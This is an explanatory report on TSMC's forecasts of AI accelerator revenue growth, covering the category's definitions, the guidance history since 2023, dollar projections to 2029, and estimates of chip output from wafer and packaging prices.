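# TSMC's forecasts of AI accelerator revenue growth

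## What TSMC counts as AI accelerator revenue

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Since July 2023 it has given investors five-year forecasts of its revenue growth from these chips. Forecasters of AI progress watch the growth rate because it is one of the few public signs of how many AI chips the world will have towards the end of the decade. TSMC is also unusually well placed to forecast this growth. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that customers now start working with the company at least two to three years ahead. He also forecast growth approaching the mid-to-high 50s percent a year from 2024 to 2029.

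The forecast growth rate applies only to the part of TSMC's revenue that the company calls AI accelerators. TSMC has changed its definition of this category once, and the category excludes some chips used in AI data centres. It is also much smaller than high-performance computing, the reporting segment that people often mistake for it.

### What a foundry sells, and to whom

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC's clients include Nvidia and Apple (NBC Bay Area, 2024), which design their own processors. TSMC prints many copies of a design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and each copy becomes a separate die. It mainly sells wafers, but for AI processors it usually also sells advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one unit. Its main packaging method for AI chips is called CoWoS. In its annual report for 2024,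 TSMC widened its definition of the foundry industry to include packaging, testing and the making of masks, the stencils used to print circuits.

The same annual report describes the foundry business as an upstream supplier, which is a fair description for AI chips. A cloud company such as Microsoft buys accelerators from Nvidia, often inside finished servers. Nvidia pays TSMC for wafers and packaging, and other firms for memory. TSMC's executives therefore call cloud providers their "customers' customers", although Wei said in January 2026 that these companies had begun asking TSMC directly for capacity.

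TSMC's share of the final price depends largely on the designer's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Goldman Sachs analyst Bruce Lu calculated TSMC's growth by assuming that its customers earned gross margins of 60% or more. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, answered that this was too high for the average customer, though it might be right for some.

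Suppose a designer of AI chips spends $40 of every $100 in revenue on the direct cost of its product. TSMC, the memory makers and all other suppliers split that $40. The cloud company usually spends more than $100, because it also needs the rest of the server. So a dollar of AI accelerator revenue at TSMC corresponds to several dollars of spending further down the supply chain. The ratio is lower when a cloud company designs its own chip, because it pays less margin to other companies and a larger share of its spending reaches TSMC. Comparing TSMC's AI revenue with Nvidia's sales or cloud companies' budgets therefore means comparing prices at different points in the chain.

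### Guidance and compound growth

Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own results, not a promise. TSMC holds quarterly earnings calls, where executives present results and take analysts' questions. It opens these calls by warning that actual results may differ materially from what the executives say.

TSMC's near-term guidance is precise. For the first quarter of 2024, TSMC (2024) had forecast revenue of $18.0 billion to $18.8 billion, and actual revenue was slightly above that range, at $18.87 billion. TSMC has also had to lower its guidance. In July 2023 it told investors to expect that year's revenue to fall by around 10%, having earlier forecast a fall in the low to mid single digits. The five-year guidance for AI accelerators is much less precise, because TSMC states it as a growth rate, in phrases such as "mid-to-high-fifties", with no dollar amounts.

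That growth rate is a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would take a starting value to an end value.

CAGR = (end value ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

For example:

- Revenue of $10 billion that grows by 50% a year for five years reaches 10 × 1.5^5 = $75.9 billion.
- In reverse, (75.9 ÷ 10)^(1 ÷ 5) − 1 = 0.50, a CAGR of 50%.

The starting value is for the base year, which is 2024 in the current guidance. Five years of growth from 2024 end in 2029. The five annual steps span six calendar years, so they are easy to miscount.

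A CAGR also depends only on starting and ending revenue, so a five-year rate is not a forecast for any single year. In the example, revenue could double to $20 billion in the first year and then grow by about 40% a year, and the CAGR would still be 50%.

### Server AI processors: the 2023 definition

TSMC first gave a figure for its AI business in July 2023. Wei called the category server AI processors and defined it as "CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators that are performing training and inference functions". Training means building an AI model from data, and inference means running the finished model. GPUs, originally graphics processors, do most of both. CPUs are the general-purpose processors in every server.

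TSMC's original category included CPUs only if they were used for AI work. The category made up about 6% of TSMC's revenue at the time.

The proviso is hard for a manufacturer to apply, because the same model of CPU can run a payroll database in one data centre and a chatbot in another, and TSMC can't tell which from the wafer. When an analyst asked how TSMC judged whether AI demand was real, Liu said that it assumed in its model that a certain percentage of data-centre processors were AI processors, and calculated demand from there. Liu was describing the demand forecast, not the accounts, but the answer suggests that TSMC partly relied on estimates to decide what fell within the early category.

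TSMC has also changed what it means by "AI accelerators". In 2023 the term was one item on the list, separate from GPUs, and presumably meant chips built specially for AI. Since 2025 TSMC has used it for the whole category, including GPUs.

TSMC still used the older term in April 2024, when NBC Bay Area reported that the company expected revenue from server AI processors to more than double that year.

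### AI accelerators: the definition since January 2025

TSMC changed the definition on its January 2025 earnings call (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Wei said that the category now covered three kinds of chip used for training or inference in data centres: AI GPUs, AI ASICs and HBM controllers. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for one kind of job. AI ASICs are the custom chips that companies such as Google design for their own AI work.

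TSMC's figure includes HBM controllers, a term that probably refers to the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each stack of memory that manages the traffic between the memory and the processor. Memory manufacturers supply the memory dies above it, and TSMC's figure excludes their value. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed HBM base dies among the products driving demand for the company's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. HBM controllers make it harder to estimate the number of processors from TSMC's figure, because they add revenue but no processors.

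| Type of chip | Server AI processors (2023 and 2024) | AI accelerators (since January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for AI in data centres | Included | Included |
| Custom AI chips for data centres | Included | Included |
| Server CPUs | Included when doing AI work | Excluded |
| HBM controllers | Not on the list | Included |
| Networking chips | Not on the list | Not on the list; probably excluded |
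| AI chips in phones, PCs and cars | Excluded | Excluded |

Both definitions list products without mentioning manufacturing steps, so revenue from a GPU presumably includes TSMC's packaging as well as the wafer, though the wording is not explicit.

Because TSMC changed what it counts, figures from before and after January 2025 do not form one series. In April 2024 TSMC expected server AI processor revenue to more than double during the year, and the following January Wei said that AI accelerator revenue had more than tripled. Demand may well have beaten the forecast by that much, but some of the difference could also come from dropping CPUs, which were probably growing more slowly than GPUs, and from adding HBM controllers. The two statements alone are not enough to separate these effects. For the same reason, the 6% figure from July 2023 is a poor starting point for calculating growth to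 2025 or later.

### CPUs and networking chips

EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) reports that Wei told analysts in October 2026 that AI accelerator growth would probably exceed the existing forecast and that the measure excludes server CPUs. This is the clearest statement that CPUs are now outside the category.

The exclusion of CPUs matters more than it did a year or two earlier because of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by running programs, searching and calling other software. CPUs do much of that work. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described a resurgence of CPUs in AI data centres and said the resulting demand adds to the demand for AI accelerators. Wei also said that nearly all the companies designing these CPUs are TSMC's customers, whether the chips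 use x86, Arm or RISC-V. TSMC will therefore probably receive a good part of the new CPU spending, but none of it will count as AI accelerator revenue.

It is less clear whether TSMC counts networking chips, which carry data between the thousands of processors in an AI data centre. The January 2025 definition does not mention them. The best further evidence is in 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the October 2026 call with a transcript. There Wei describes AI accelerators as the underlying support for TSMC's AI business, then says that CPUs for agents and networking chips add further to demand. Since Wei groups networking chips with CPUs, which are definitely excluded, networking chips are probably excluded too, though Wei does not say so outright.

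Excluding revenue from CPUs and switches makes the accelerator figure more useful for estimating how many GPUs and custom AI chips TSMC will make. But the figure understates TSMC's total revenue from the AI boom, and the shortfall is likely to widen if agents keep raising demand for CPUs.

### The much larger HPC segment

TSMC splits its revenue by the kind of product its chips go into. The largest segment is high-performance computing, or HPC; the others include smartphones, cars and the "internet of things", meaning connected devices. AI accelerators are part of HPC, and Wei has called them the strongest driver of its growth. But HPC also covers PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and mobile-phone base stations, according to TSMC's annual report. HPC revenue therefore includes the server CPUs that the accelerator figure leaves out.

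HPC revenue is easy to confuse with AI accelerator revenue because TSMC publishes HPC's share of revenue every quarter, whereas it gave the accelerators' share for 2024 and 2025 only on its earnings call the following January. The HPC figures have also risen steeply.

| Period | HPC's share of TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 43% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 58% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 61% |
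| Second quarter of 2026 | 66% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 68% |

The 2023 figure for HPC's share of revenue is calculated from numbers given on the January 2025 call. In 2024, HPC revenue grew by 58% and total revenue by 33.9%, both in Taiwan dollars, and HPC made up 51% of the total. Its share in 2023 was therefore about 43% (51 × 1.339 ÷ 1.58), which is consistent with the 44% that TSMC reported for the second quarter of that year.

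In January 2026, TSMC said AI accelerators had made up a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue. HPC as a whole made up 58%, or about $71 billion of $122 billion. If high teens means 17% to 19%, accelerators accounted for 29% to 33% of HPC revenue, so treating all HPC revenue as AI accelerator revenue would overstate the latter about threefold.

Growth in HPC revenue is also a poor proxy for growth in accelerator revenue. HPC revenue rose by 20%, 20% and 22% in the first three quarters of 2026, which compounds to about 76% in nine months. Accelerators very likely account for much of that increase, but the segment also includes CPUs for agents and presumably networking chips, and Wei named both as growing sources of demand. The quarterly HPC figure does not break down the increase by type of chip.

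## Which growth forecast is current

The current forecast dates from January 2026, when TSMC said that growth in AI accelerator revenue would approach the mid-to-high 50s percent a year from 2024 to 2029. TSMC has not replaced that figure. But Wei, its chief executive, pointed to the top of the range in April 2026 and beyond it in July, and EconoTimes reported a similar remark from the October call, so he now considers the forecast too low.

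The table lists TSMC's long-term forecasts since 2023. The first three cover server AI processors, the older category that included some CPUs.

| Earnings call | Forecast growth in AI revenue | Period | Target for growth in total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Close to 50% a year | Next five years | 15% to 20% a year, 2021 to 2026 |
| January 2024 | 50% a year | To 2027 | No new target |
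| April 2024 | 50% a year | Next five years, to 2028 | No new target |
| January 2025 | Approaching mid-40s percent a year | 2024 to 2029 | Approaching 20% a year, 2024 to 2029 |
| October 2025 | A little better than mid-40s | 2024 to 2029 | No new target |
| January 2026 | Approaching mid-to-high 50s percent a year | 2024 to 2029 | Approaching 25% a year, 2024 to 2029 |
| April 2026 | Towards the higher 50s | 2024 to 2029 | No new target |
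| July 2026 | No number; stronger than before | Not stated | No new target |
| October 2026, as reported by EconoTimes | Probably above the January forecast | Not stated | No new target reported |

### The 50% forecasts of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 TSMC expected revenue from server AI processors, then about 6% of total revenue, to grow at close to 50% a year for five years and reach a low-teens percentage of the total. Six months later the forecast growth rate was the same, but Taipei Times (2024) reported that Wei now expected AI to bring in more than a high-teens share by 2027. In TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), Wei raised the expected share again, to more than 20% by 2028. He also forecast a low-teens share for 2024, a level TSMC had expected in July 2023 to take five years to reach.

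None of these upgrades showed in the growth rate, because each forecast started from a larger base.

The forecast share also depends on how fast the rest of TSMC grows. If AI revenue starts at 6% of the total and grows by 50% a year, while total revenue grows by 15% to 20%, AI reaches 18% to 23% of revenue after five years, well above the low teens that TSMC forecast. The target for total revenue ran from 2021 to 2026, as TSMC's director of investor relations, Jeff Su, says in Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, and this probably explains the gap. TSMC expected revenue to shrink by about 10% in 2023, so it had to grow faster afterwards to hit the target, by about 25% a year on Bruce Lu's calculation. If total revenue grew at that pace for five years, AI would reach about 15% of it, close to TSMC's forecast.

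### A lower rate from a higher base

TSMC almost certainly upgraded its forecast in January 2025, even though it lowered the growth rate to the mid-40s. It had moved the base year to 2024, when AI accelerator revenue more than tripled. In the transcript from Equibles, Wei describes 2024 as an "already higher base".

A rough comparison for 2028, taking 2023 as the starting point of the earlier forecast:

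- Under the April 2024 forecast, revenue in 2028 would be 1.5^5 = 7.6 times its 2023 level.
- Under the January 2025 forecast, revenue triples in 2024 and then grows by 45% a year for four years, which gives 3 × 1.45^4 = 13.3 times its 2023 level.

TSMC redefined the category in between, so the two multiples do not measure quite the same thing. Still, the gap is probably too wide for the new definition to explain.

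By October 2025 the mid-40s figure was out of date. In TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Wei said that growth was "a little bit better than that" and promised an update early in 2026. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked whether the forecast would hold despite limits on Nvidia's sales to China, where US export controls and the Chinese government's discouragement of American chips were both reducing sales. Wei said that AI growth would be very strong even without the Chinese market, and agreed with Chan that 40% a year or more was still achievable.

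In January 2026, TSMC raised both long-term forecasts, predicting that annual growth would approach the mid-to-high 50s percent for AI accelerators and 25% for total revenue. Growth of 57% a year instead of 45% would bring AI accelerator revenue in 2029 to 9.5 times its 2024 level instead of 6.4 times, about 50% more. People who quote the forecast tend to omit the word "approach", which suggests a rate slightly below the stated range.

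### Since January 2026

On the January call, Lu referred to the new forecast as "50% plus". Su corrected him, saying the "official guidance" was mid-to-high 50s percent growth from 2024 to 2029. Nothing Wei has said about the forecast since then has been official guidance.

In April 2026 Lu asked whether faster growth in AI use had changed the forecast. Wei answered that it was "toward higher 50s of the CAGR that we observe", according to TSMC's transcript. That is the upper end of the existing range. TSMC did not mention the growth rate in its prepared remarks. In July Chan asked if TSMC was ready to revise the figure. Wei declined to give a number because it kept increasing, and said only that growth was "stronger than what we said before" (TSMC). The October remark reported by EconoTimes, that growth would probably exceed the existing forecast, is consistent with this.

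A forecaster who needs a number should therefore use the January 2026 range, give its date, and add that TSMC expects to beat it. A figure of 60% or more may well be right, but it would be the forecaster's own estimate, not TSMC's guidance.

The 25% target for total revenue also looks out of date. Revenue grew by 35.9% in 2025, and in July TSMC expected growth of slightly above 40% in 2026. That would bring 2026 revenue to about 1.9 times its 2024 level. Growth of 25% a year for five years would bring 2029 revenue to 3.05 times the 2024 level, so to only meet the target, TSMC would have to slow to about 17% a year from 2027 to 2029. Nothing Wei said in July suggests he expects such a slowdown. When an analyst asked for a sales outlook beyond 2026, he said only that the next few years would be very good for TSMC.

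### How TSMC arrives at a forecast

TSMC forecasts demand to decide how much factory capacity to build, and Wei gave the fullest account of its method in October 2025. Several teams estimate demand both from the top down and from the bottom up. Wei did not define these terms, but a top-down estimate normally starts from the size of a whole market, and a bottom-up estimate adds up what individual customers plan to buy. TSMC has more than 500 customers to ask, and it sees their product plans early because developing a leading-edge technology and product, preparing the capacity and reaching high-volume production takes more than five years.

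TSMC's first AI forecast, in 2023, seems to have relied more heavily on a model. Liu said TSMC had assumed a certain share of AI processors in data centres, but his full reply was more cautious. Counterpoint Research also quotes him as saying that TSMC could not predict whether the sudden demand would continue or flatten out the following year.

Since then TSMC has begun talking to the cloud companies that its customers supply. Wei told Sunny Lin of UBS in October 2025 that this was the big difference from earlier expansions, when TSMC spoke only to its own customers and did an internal study. TSMC now asks the cloud companies how they use AI in products such as search engines and social media, then judges how much that use will grow.

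This makes the forecast better informed but also ties it to the expectations of the companies buying the chips. On the same call, Lu said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked of $3 trillion to $4 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030. From about $600 billion of spending in 2025, that implied growth of about 40% a year, close to TSMC's forecast at the time. Wei answered that TSMC's figure was in line with its major customers' own forecasts. Nvidia's projections and TSMC's guidance are therefore not independent evidence.

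TSMC reduces the total its customers ask for when it estimates demand. Wei said in July 2026 that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive. Competition between customers could also inflate the total. If three chip designers each plan to win half of the same market, their combined orders come to one and a half times what the market will buy. TSMC has not disclosed how much it takes off the total, and Wei admitted that its judgement might be wrong.

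TSMC also follows the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage. Wei had asked cloud companies about electricity too. In January 2026 he said one had told him that it had planned its power supply five or six years earlier, and that the bottleneck was TSMC's silicon.

TSMC has not published the assumptions about AI use behind its forecast. In January 2026, Lu asked how many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) and how many gigawatts of data centres the guidance would support. Wei said that each generation of chips could handle so many more tokens that he had lost track, and he gave no figure for gigawatts either. Outsiders therefore can't directly test the forecast against data on AI use.

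### The bubble question

On the same January call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan said that investors were concerned about an AI bubble and that the upswing had already lasted a little longer than a typical chip cycle. Wei took the question to be whether AI demand was real, and replied, "I'm also very nervous about it". TSMC was planning to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and Wei said that doing this carelessly would be a disaster.

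Wei had spent the previous three or four months questioning customers and cloud providers. The cloud providers showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow, and one said that AI had brought more customers to its social media and software. Wei also checked their finances and found that they were "very rich". He added that AI had raised productivity in TSMC's own factories by 1% or 2%. This persuaded him that AI demand was real. He said the demand looked endless to him, but that he did not know whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row.

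This evidence is useful but not very strong. Most of it came from companies that were asking TSMC for more capacity and had good reason to sound confident. They can afford the chips they order now, but they could still cut their orders if AI earns less than they hope. Their wealth is also little evidence about AI companies that depend on outside funding. In July 2026, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research pointed out that some of TSMC's direct customers were investing in AI demand and helping to finance it. Wei said TSMC did not do this itself, and did not discuss whether such demand would last. The best reason to take Wei's checks seriously is that TSMC would be left with underused factories if he were wrong.

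By July 2026 Wei was willing to predict very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he was not sure whether demand would dip before then. A dip would not necessarily contradict the guidance, which is not a forecast for any single year.

Wei ended his January answer by mentioning the 25% target for total revenue and adding that "we used to be conservative, you know that". He probably meant that TSMC usually errs on the low side. Its recent forecasts for total revenue support this:

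| Year | Growth forecast in January | Later result or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Low to mid-20s percent | 30% |
| 2025 | Close to mid-20s percent | 35.9% |
| 2026 | Close to 30% | Slightly above 40%, as forecast in July |

However, all three years fall within the AI boom. In 2023, when demand for other chips was weak, TSMC had to revise its forecast down. We cannot judge from its caution in good years how well it would foresee a downturn.

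### The spending behind the forecast

TSMC's capital expenditure (capex) shows how much it is investing to meet the demand it expects. Most of this goes on factories and equipment for its most advanced processes.

| Year | Plan early in the year | Latest plan | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28–32 billion | – | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $38–42 billion | $40–42 billion | $40.9 billion |
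| 2026 | $52–56 billion | $60–64 billion | $26.8 billion in the first half |

The midpoint of TSMC's latest range for 2026 capital spending is about 50% above what it spent in 2025. In October 2025 the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that capital spending at a company of TSMC's size was unlikely to jump suddenly in any one year. Three months later he announced a plan to increase it by at least a quarter, and in July 2026 he raised the planned amount again.

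A new factory takes two to three years to build, so Wei expected the 2026 budget to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. Most of the new capacity should arrive in 2028 and 2029, so the spending is better evidence for revenue in those last two years of the guidance than for the next year.

Growth in capex also overstates growth in capacity. Wei said that the July increase came mainly from rising demand, but partly from inflation in tool prices. Each new generation of factory also costs more. Huang said in January that the same monthly output of wafers requires substantially more capex at 2 nanometres than at 3 nanometres. Not all of the new capacity is for AI, since phone makers use the same advanced processes.

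Huang has said that if TSMC does its job right, revenue should grow faster than capex over the next several years. In 2026, capex will probably grow faster, by about half compared with a little over 40% for revenue. To meet that goal, TSMC will need either fast revenue growth later in the decade or slower growth in spending. It has some room to adjust its spending. In July it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion there, but Wei would not commit to a schedule because the timing depends on the market and customers' needs.

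## Turning the growth rate into yearly revenue

If AI accelerator revenue grows by 57% a year, it will rise from roughly $12.6 billion in 2024 to about $120 billion in 2029. TSMC has published neither figure. These and all later dollar figures for accelerators are calculations from TSMC's statements, and are only as precise as the wording of those statements.

### Accelerator revenue in 2024 and 2025

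Multiplying TSMC's total revenue by the accelerators' share gives an estimate of accelerator revenue for a past year. In the transcript from Equibles, Wei puts the 2024 share at "close to mid-teens percent". Mid-teens usually means about 15%, and "close to" suggests slightly less, so 13% to 15% is a reasonable range. For 2025, TSMC said "high-teens percent", or about 17% to 19%.

| Year | Total revenue | Accelerators' share | Accelerator revenue |
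|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $69 billion | about 6% (server AI processors) | about $4 billion |
| 2024 | $90 billion, up 30% | 13% to 15% | $11.7–13.5 billion |
| 2025 | $122 billion, up 35.9% | 17% to 19% | $20.7–23.2 billion |
| 2026 | about $176 billion, up 44% (forecast) | Not yet given | – |

The calculation should stay in US dollars. TSMC also reports in Taiwan dollars, and growth rates in the two currencies can differ a lot. According to EconoTimes, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 50.9% from a year earlier in Taiwan dollars but 41.2% in US dollars. TSMC's long-term target for total revenue is in US dollars, and its accelerator forecast presumably is too, although TSMC did not name a currency for it.

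### Projecting to 2029

The projection takes three steps:

- Take the middle of the range for 2024: 14% of $90 billion is $12.6 billion.
- Compound the growth rate over five years: 1.57^5 = 9.54.
- Multiply the two: 12.6 × 9.54 = $120 billion.

The 57% growth rate is a judgement about what "mid-to-high 50s" means. A forecaster who gives weight to the word "approach" might use 55%, while Wei's April 2026 remark about the higher 50s supports 58%. The starting share is also uncertain, so the table shows 2029 revenue for different growth rates and starting shares, with the superseded 45% forecast for comparison.

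| Share of revenue in 2024 | 45% a year | 55% a year | 57% a year | 58% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $75 billion | $105 billion | $112 billion | $115 billion |
| 14% | $81 billion | $113 billion | $120 billion | $124 billion |
| 15% | $87 billion | $121 billion | $129 billion | $133 billion |

The current guidance is therefore consistent with AI accelerator revenue of about $105 billion to $133 billion. Changing the assumed 2024 share by one percentage point changes the result by almost $9 billion, about as much as changing the growth rate by two points. Much of the uncertainty thus comes from the 2024 share, and TSMC could remove that part by publishing the exact figure.

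For the years in between, a better estimate starts from 2025 revenue, which was probably about $22 billion (18% of $122 billion), and applies the 53% yearly growth needed to reach the same $120 billion. Applying 57% every year is simpler, but it gives a figure for 2025 that is below the $22 billion estimate.

| Year | 45% a year from 2024 | 57% a year from 2024 | 53% a year from the 2025 estimate |
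|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13 billion | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion | $22 billion |
| 2026 | $26 billion | $31 billion | $34 billion |
| 2027 | $38 billion | $49 billion | $51 billion |
| 2028 | $56 billion | $77 billion | $79 billion |
| 2029 | $81 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |

The 57% average already includes the fast growth of 2025, so applying it to the 2025 figure, the latest available, gives $133 billion in 2029, which is 11% too high. Given the ranges for both shares, the annual growth rate needed from 2025 could be anywhere from 48% to 58%.

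Revenue is also concentrated at the end of the period. On the path that starts from the 2025 estimate, about 39% of accelerator revenue from 2025 to 2029 comes in 2029. A one-year delay in growth would therefore remove a large part of the five-year total.

### Accelerators as a share of TSMC

In January 2025 TSMC expected total revenue to grow by almost 20% a year, which would bring it to $224 billion in 2029. Accelerator revenue of $81 billion would be about 36% of that. The January 2026 forecasts imply total revenue of $275 billion and an accelerator share of about 44%, with a range of 38% to 48% across the combinations in the table above.

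AI accelerators account for about $39 billion of the $51 billion difference between the two forecasts of TSMC's total revenue in 2029. TSMC therefore raised its total revenue target mainly because it expected more from AI chips. The January 2026 forecasts imply that its other revenue will grow about 15% a year, compared with 13% in the earlier forecasts.

### The forecasts for 2028 in dollars

TSMC's cut from 50% to the mid-40s in January 2025 was an upgrade because the new rate started from a higher base. In dollars, the older and newer forecasts for 2028 compare as follows:

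- From 2023: 6% of $69 billion is $4.2 billion, and five years of growth at 50% bring it to about $32 billion.
- From 2024: $12.6 billion grows at 45% for four years, to about $56 billion.

The January 2026 forecast gives about $77 billion for the same year, more than double the oldest figure.

The figure of $69 billion for 2023 revenue follows from TSMC's statement that revenue grew by 30% to $90 billion in 2024. The 6% share for accelerators is less certain, because TSMC gave it in July 2023, when the year was half over. But Wei later said that accelerator revenue had more than tripled in 2024. If it was at most $13.5 billion that year, it was below $4.5 billion in 2023, or less than 6.5% of revenue, so 6% is plausible.

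The change of definition probably had little effect on TSMC's AI revenue figure for 2024. In October 2024, before the change, Taipei Times (2024) reported that Wei expected revenue from server AI processors to more than triple that year and reach about 15% of total revenue. That was still a forecast, but in January 2025 Wei gave almost the same growth and share under the new definition. Most of the improvement on the April 2024 forecast therefore probably came from demand.

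Even under assumptions that narrow the gap, the newer forecast gives much higher revenue for 2028 than the older one. The older forecast reaches $34 billion if AI accelerator revenue was $4.5 billion in 2023, and the newer one reaches $52 billion if accelerators made up 13% of TSMC's revenue in 2024.

### Did revenue double in 2025?

In January 2025 TSMC also forecast that AI accelerator revenue would double in 2025. Growth probably fell somewhat short of that. The stated shares imply growth of between 54% (from $13.5 billion to $20.7 billion) and 98% (from $11.7 billion to $23.2 billion), with a middle estimate of 74%.

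For AI accelerator revenue to double, it would have had to make up 19% to 22% of TSMC's 2025 revenue, depending on its 2024 share. In his prepared remarks in January 2026, Wei gave the 2025 share as "high-teens" but didn't mention the doubling forecast. That share is close to the bottom of the range, so accelerator revenue may have almost doubled.

Total revenue, by contrast, easily beat its forecast that year. Accelerators accounted for roughly $7 billion to $11 billion of the $32 billion increase, so most of it came from other chips. Revenue from everything except accelerators grew by 26% to 32%.

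This weakens the argument that TSMC's accelerator guidance must be cautious because the company usually beats its forecasts. Its recent record of beating them is for total revenue. Only two of its yearly accelerator forecasts can be checked, and TSMC easily beat the one for 2024 but probably missed the one for 2025. Growth of 74% was still well above the mid-40s percent that TSMC then expected as a five-year average, so the likely miss doesn't suggest that the long-term forecast was too high.

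### The 25% target for total revenue

In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth again, to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That would bring revenue to about $176 billion.

The quarterly figures are consistent with this. TSMC had revenue of $35.9 billion, $40.2 billion and $46.7 billion in the first three quarters, which together is slightly more than in all of 2025. It forecasts $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the fourth quarter, which would make the year's total $175 billion to $177 billion.

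When TSMC set its 25% target in January, with close to 30% growth expected in 2026, it needed growth of about 20% a year from 2027 to 2029 to reach the target. With the October forecast, it needs only about 16% a year.

TSMC could reach that in 2027 even if its quarterly revenue stayed at the level it expects for the end of 2026. Four quarters at $53.3 billion, the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast, would total $213 billion, 21% more than in 2026. In the transcript published by 张, Wei says TSMC expects annual capacity for its 2-nanometre family to more than double in 2027. He also says TSMC is planning cautiously for that year because higher component prices and the economy are hurting consumer markets. Weakness in those markets could slow TSMC's growth, but they are a shrinking part of its business.

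The two long-term forecasts also no longer fit together well. Suppose accelerators bring in $34 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2029. If TSMC only just met the 25% target, revenue from everything else would grow from about $142 billion in 2026 to about $155 billion in 2029, or about 3% a year. But those other products include server CPUs and probably networking chips, and Wei says demand for both is rising. This is further evidence that the 25% target is out of date.

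The 44% share for accelerators in 2029 depends on this target, so it doesn't apply to higher forecasts of total revenue. If total revenue grew by 25% a year from 2026 instead of 2024, it would reach about $343 billion in 2029, and $120 billion from accelerators would be 35% of it.

TSMC will presumably give accelerators' share of 2026 revenue in January 2027. If it is 20%, accelerator revenue will have grown by about 60%, to about $35 billion. If it is 25%, accelerator revenue will have doubled to $44 billion, and growth of 40% a year would then be enough to reach $120 billion in 2029.

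## Estimating chip output from TSMC's revenue

There are two ways to estimate chip output from AI accelerator revenue. Dividing revenue by TSMC's revenue per chip gives the number of chips, about 7 million in 2025 if all of them had been Nvidia's B300. Multiplying growth in revenue by growth in performance per dollar gives growth in computing power of slightly more than 2x a year. The first method suits a recent year because it needs the prices and sizes of actual chips, while the second suits forecasts to 2029, when most of the chips will be designs that nobody has priced yet.

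### Counting chips

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000, a 4-nanometre one at $18,500 and a 5-nanometre one at $17,500, give or take roughly 10%. TSMC also does its packaging on wafers. Epoch AI puts these at $12,000 for the simpler form of CoWoS and $17,000 for CoWoS-L, the form that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need. TSMC's revenue from one finished chip is then:

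(dies per chip × wafer price ÷ good dies per wafer + packaging wafer price ÷ packages per wafer) ÷ share of packages that work

The last division is there because a failed package also ruins the dies inside it.

The B300 belongs to the Blackwell generation. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted that Blackwell would outsell its successor, Rubin, in 2026.

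| Input for one B300 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 4-nanometre wafer | $18,500 | $16,000–20,000 |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 60 | – |
| Share of dies that work | 67% | 50–85% |
| Two good dies | $920 | $630–1,330 |
| Price of a packaging wafer | $17,000 | – |
| Packages that fit on a wafer | 14 | 12–16 |
| Share of packages that work | 93% | 90–95% |
| TSMC's revenue per finished chip | $2,300 | $1,800–3,100 |

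The prices and the range for working dies come from Epoch AI. The figure of 60 dies is based on the assumption that each is about as big as the main die of Nvidia's older H100, which SemiAnalysis gives as 814 square millimetres. The packaging counts are rougher because two such dies and eight stacks of memory cover about 2,600 square millimetres, and rectangles of that size waste a lot of a round wafer.

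TSMC's 2025 accelerator revenue of about $22 billion would pay for 9.6 million B300s at $2,300 each, with a range of 7 to 13 million. That is probably more than TSMC had the capacity to package. Epoch AI's figures imply an average capacity of about 54,000 packaging wafers a month in 2025, enough for 8.4 million B300s over the year. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used 87% of that capacity, enough for 7.3 million.

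Epoch AI's estimate of what those four designers spent on wafers and packaging is also well below TSMC's accelerator revenue. The estimate is $7.1 billion for 2024, when TSMC's accelerator revenue was about $12.6 billion, and $15.3 billion for 2025, when it was $22 billion. HBM controllers and chips from smaller designers probably explain part of the gap, and TSMC may charge more than Epoch AI assumes. If $15.3 billion were spent on B300s, rather than the full $22 billion, it would buy 6.7 million of them.

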